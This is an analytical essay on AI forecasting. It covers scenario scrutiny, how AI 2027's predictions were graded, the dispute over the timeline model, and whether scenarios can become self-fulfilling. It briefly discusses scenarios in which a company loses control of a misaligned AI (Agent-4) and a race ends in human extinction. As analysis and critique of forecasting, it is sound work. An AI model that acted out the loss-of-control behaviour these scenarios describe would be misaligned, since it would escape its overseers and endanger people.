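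Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who rely on a single scenario are more prone to anchoring, which means basing all their later estimates of a risk on their first one. For example, an official who has read only *AI 2027* may keep assuming that China is two months behind, even after better information arrives.

### Making the author write the story

In the AI Futures Project's "scenario scrutiny" test, a policy's author has to write a plausible story in which the policy succeeds. The test is mainly a way to find weak points. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives several examples of how a proposal can fail.

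Writing a scenario shows that some proposals have little content and others stop too early. A call for democratic, multinational development of AGI can leave out who builds it and who gives the orders, but a scenario writer has to specify both. If America's plan is to beat China to AGI, the writer has to decide what America does with a one-year lead, since China will then be racing to catch up. America could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of economic growth, and each choice leads to a very different story.

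A policy can also miss the main problem. Suppose Congress makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause, and events then follow *AI 2027*. When OpenBrain decides what to do about Agent-4, it fears losing control of its AI or losing the race to DeepCent. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects either fear. A supporter of liability could answer that the law is meant for ordinary misuse, or that *AI 2027* is the wrong scenario. Both replies are fair, and the argument has progressed to which future to expect.

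In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could code better than any human. While writing the scenario, the team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without ways to check compliance, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its advice about what governments should do now.

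### What if the author wants the plan to work?

Whoever writes a scenario also decides how everyone else responds. To limit this freedom, the AI Futures Project asks whether the scenario's world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. If a scenario depended on China keeping a promise, its writer would have to explain why China doesn't gain by breaking it.

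A commenter on *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* objects that leaders such as Donald Trump don't act according to their interests, and gives his tariffs as an example. A president might change policy because a foreign leader insulted him on television. If leaders do behave like this, a scenario that passes the equilibrium test may be too orderly. The AI Futures Project accepts that actors can fail to follow their interests, but wants scenario writers to explain why.

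The crash programme in *AI 2040* shows why scrutiny is not enough. Adding it improved the plan, because engineers can start on verification today, but it also added another event that has to happen. If the programme had a 50% chance of starting in time, the whole story would be half as likely as the team would have thought before noticing the gap. Yet the added detail made the story more convincing, as it did in the invasion of Poland example. An author who wants the plan to succeed can repair every hole this way, and each repair can make the story more convincing while adding another event that has to happen.

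Some evidence suggests that scenario scrutiny can restrain scenario writers. The *AI 2027* team dropped its version with slower alignment when it couldn't make the politics believable. A less scrupulous team could have published that version anyway, so scenario scrutiny seems better at catching carelessness than bias.

A better check would be to have a critic take over one actor in the story and change its decisions, as long as the new decisions fit that actor's interests. If Plan A failed whenever a critic played China, readers would have reason to worry, however plausible the original version was. Tabletop exercises already do something like this, and in one of them, Intelligence Rising, players usually broke their agreements.

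The AI Futures Project doesn't claim that passing the test proves a policy is good. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should require one, but the blueprint alone doesn't earn the builder the contract. The project also acknowledges that writing a story can make the writer more confident even when parts of the story are still confused. It thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring on one scenario, which is one reason it wants to write several.

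### How AI 2027's first year turned out

The *AI 2027* team had some reason to trust its lead author. In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that predicted the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right, but lists some exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't come.

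This is an impressive record, but its judge, Scott Alexander, also helped write *AI 2027*. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, so some would have done well by luck, and readers remember the ones who did well.

*AI 2027* allows a better test, because the AI Futures Project published its predictions in advance and scored them afterwards. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

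| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score had started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, participants expected 88% by the end of 2025, but the best system reached only 81%. Participants also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

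Part of the error on coding may come from the test. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 of the test's problems, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those audited, or about 16% of the whole test, could reject correct solutions. A system that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only 84%, just below what *AI 2027* predicted.

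The team also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. After the scenario came out, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The AI Futures Project says it would have started from a lower estimate if it had known this. So part of the gap between the prediction and reality comes from a wrong starting point rather than slower AI progress during the year.

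The overall 65% depends on how the team combined its results. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the team averaged the category scores instead. This is reasonable because computing power is easier to predict than what AI can do with it, but another grader could have chosen differently.

If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the intelligence explosion that *AI 2027* puts in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team published the scenario 21 months before the start of 2027, and 21 months of predicted progress would take about 32 months at that pace. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved its range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

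*AI 2027* has the leading company reach $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). One of the graders had already commented on the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than when they graded it. The scenario also has the leader worth $2.5 trillion in 2026. At the end of September, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*).

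### The argument over the timeline model

In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*'s dates. The model relies partly on time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

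Under that assumption, if the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 months, the one after that 4.86, and so on. However many of these periods there are, they never add up to more than 60 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after five years, whether today's AI can manage tasks of an hour or of a second.

Under this assumption, the starting point affects how long AI takes to reach a finite target, but less than it would with a constant doubling time. AI that can do one-hour tasks takes about 32 months to reach tasks that take a person a month of work, and AI that can do only one-minute tasks takes about 45 months. With a constant doubling time of six months, the figures would be about 44 and 80 months. titotal objected that readers learn little about the evidence from a model with so much of its answer built in, and that very different curves fit the few data points equally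 well.

The authors accepted some of the criticisms but defended the accelerating curve. They argued that somebody who can handle a one-year project needs few new skills to handle a two-year one, whereas going from one hour to two may require more. They also argued that if an AI could match people on projects of any length, its time horizon would have to become infinite at some point. These are decent reasons to expect some acceleration, but they don't establish that the right figure is 10%.

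titotal also noticed that a graph the team had shared didn't match its model. This turned out to matter for the grading. METR's time horizons at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the faulty graph. The same data can therefore make *AI 2027* look accurate or about 50% too fast.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the acceleration seemed to be happening, but that it was hard to tell because METR's tasks had become too easy for the best systems. *AI 2027*'s model predicts a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. This is one of the most important predictions for 2026, but it may be impossible to grade, because METR said in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

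### Does the record test the committee's vote?

*AI 2027* has two endings that share every event up to October 2027, so events in 2025 and 2026 cannot show which ending is more likely. Even if all its forecasts about revenue and coding proved correct, readers would still not know whether a real committee would vote to slow down or whether slowing down would help.

The early predictions were also the easiest. The team says one passage, about how companies train AI to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. For most of 2025, *AI 2027* could extend existing trends, a method that beat the experts in Tetlock's research. A stricter grading would compare the scenario with a forecast that only extended trends. Predicting how ten people will vote on ambiguous evidence requires a different skill.

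A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly argues that nobody can grade a claim that a system is aligned until something goes badly wrong, whereas coding ability has a score. The vote in *AI 2027* is about this kind of claim.

Some of the 2025 results are indirectly relevant to the vote. The leading company had a much smaller advantage over its American rivals than OpenBrain has, so it has less lead time to give up. Another reader doubts that any company is in the lead, since each is ahead in different areas. Companies also update their models frequently instead of finishing one and starting the next. If both trends continue, there may never be a single Agent-4 or a single OpenBrain, and several companies might make dozens of small decisions instead of one company making a large one.

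### Can a story about a race start one?

A forecast can affect the thing it describes. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The chip industry then used this pattern to plan its research. Moore eventually called the trend more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

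Some people worry that *AI 2027* could do the same for an AI race. Abraham and colleagues' model shows how this might happen. When the model assumes the larger loss from a catastrophe, each country prefers to match its rival's choice to hold back or accelerate. A country should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below 40%. A convincing story that raised its estimate from 30% to 50% would lead it to accelerate, even if the rival hadn't changed anything. If the rival read the same story, both would race.

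There seems to be little evidence that any company or government sped up because of *AI 2027*. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, whether the United States might pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The same argument wins the vote in the scenario's race ending, but American officials had been making it for years, so Vance could have made it without reading the scenario.

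The scenario could also have the opposite effect, since the race it describes ends with everyone dead. If it frightened governments into slowing AI down, its predictions would fail because people had believed them. That would be a good outcome, but anyone grading the predictions would have trouble telling whether they failed because the warning worked or because they were wrong from the start.

*AI 2040* tries to use this influence deliberately. The AI Futures Project thinks the heads of the leading AI companies understand the danger and continue anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals. It wants to give people a better alternative to support, and argues that this alternative can happen if enough people support it. Plan A is more likely to succeed if each government expects the other to join, so a popular story about it might help a little. But people who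 hope a story will come true have another reason to make it sound more likely than it is.

### What RAND found missing

Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and conclude that the methods for forecasting it are immature. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because it hasn't arrived. Success with precise, near-term questions, such as next year's test scores, may not carry over to vague, long-term ones. There is also no evidence about whether to put more trust in AI researchers, who don't know forecasting, or skilled forecasters, who don't know the technology.

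Sarma and colleagues are also concerned about the lack of independent scrutiny. One person or a small team usually builds each influential model, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find errors. The field needs more critiques like titotal's, but that one was volunteer work. Forecasters and AI companies also belong to the same social circles, so they may all make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues want institutions outside the companies to test the models, as already happens with climate and economic forecasts.

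The researchers' own review is not fully independent of the companies it discusses, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the text. Early drafts included invented citations, which the researchers checked and corrected. They found no consistent bias but acknowledge that the models could share blind spots. The review is still useful because its main criticisms are easy to verify.

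Sarma and colleagues say it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That may be true for a government starting to hire experts, but it isn't true for Plan A, because there would be no time to start it if companies automated AI research in 2027.

One useful proposal is for the leading developer to ask forecasters conditional questions. They would estimate how the arrival date of AGI changes if a government invests more or signs a treaty, instead of estimating only the date itself. The company could ask how likely its rival is to overtake it within six months if it pauses for three, and how likely if it doesn't. It could check only one of these forecasts, because it will either pause or not. But over many smaller decisions, it would learn whether its forecasters are accurate.

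They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI doing more than half of AI research. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that the company put the share of this work led by Claude at 26% in August. Anthropic says it was below 1% in February. However, Claude leads this work under human supervision, which is not the same as automating it, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. A government that wanted to use such a figure as a trigger would first need someone outside the company to measure it.
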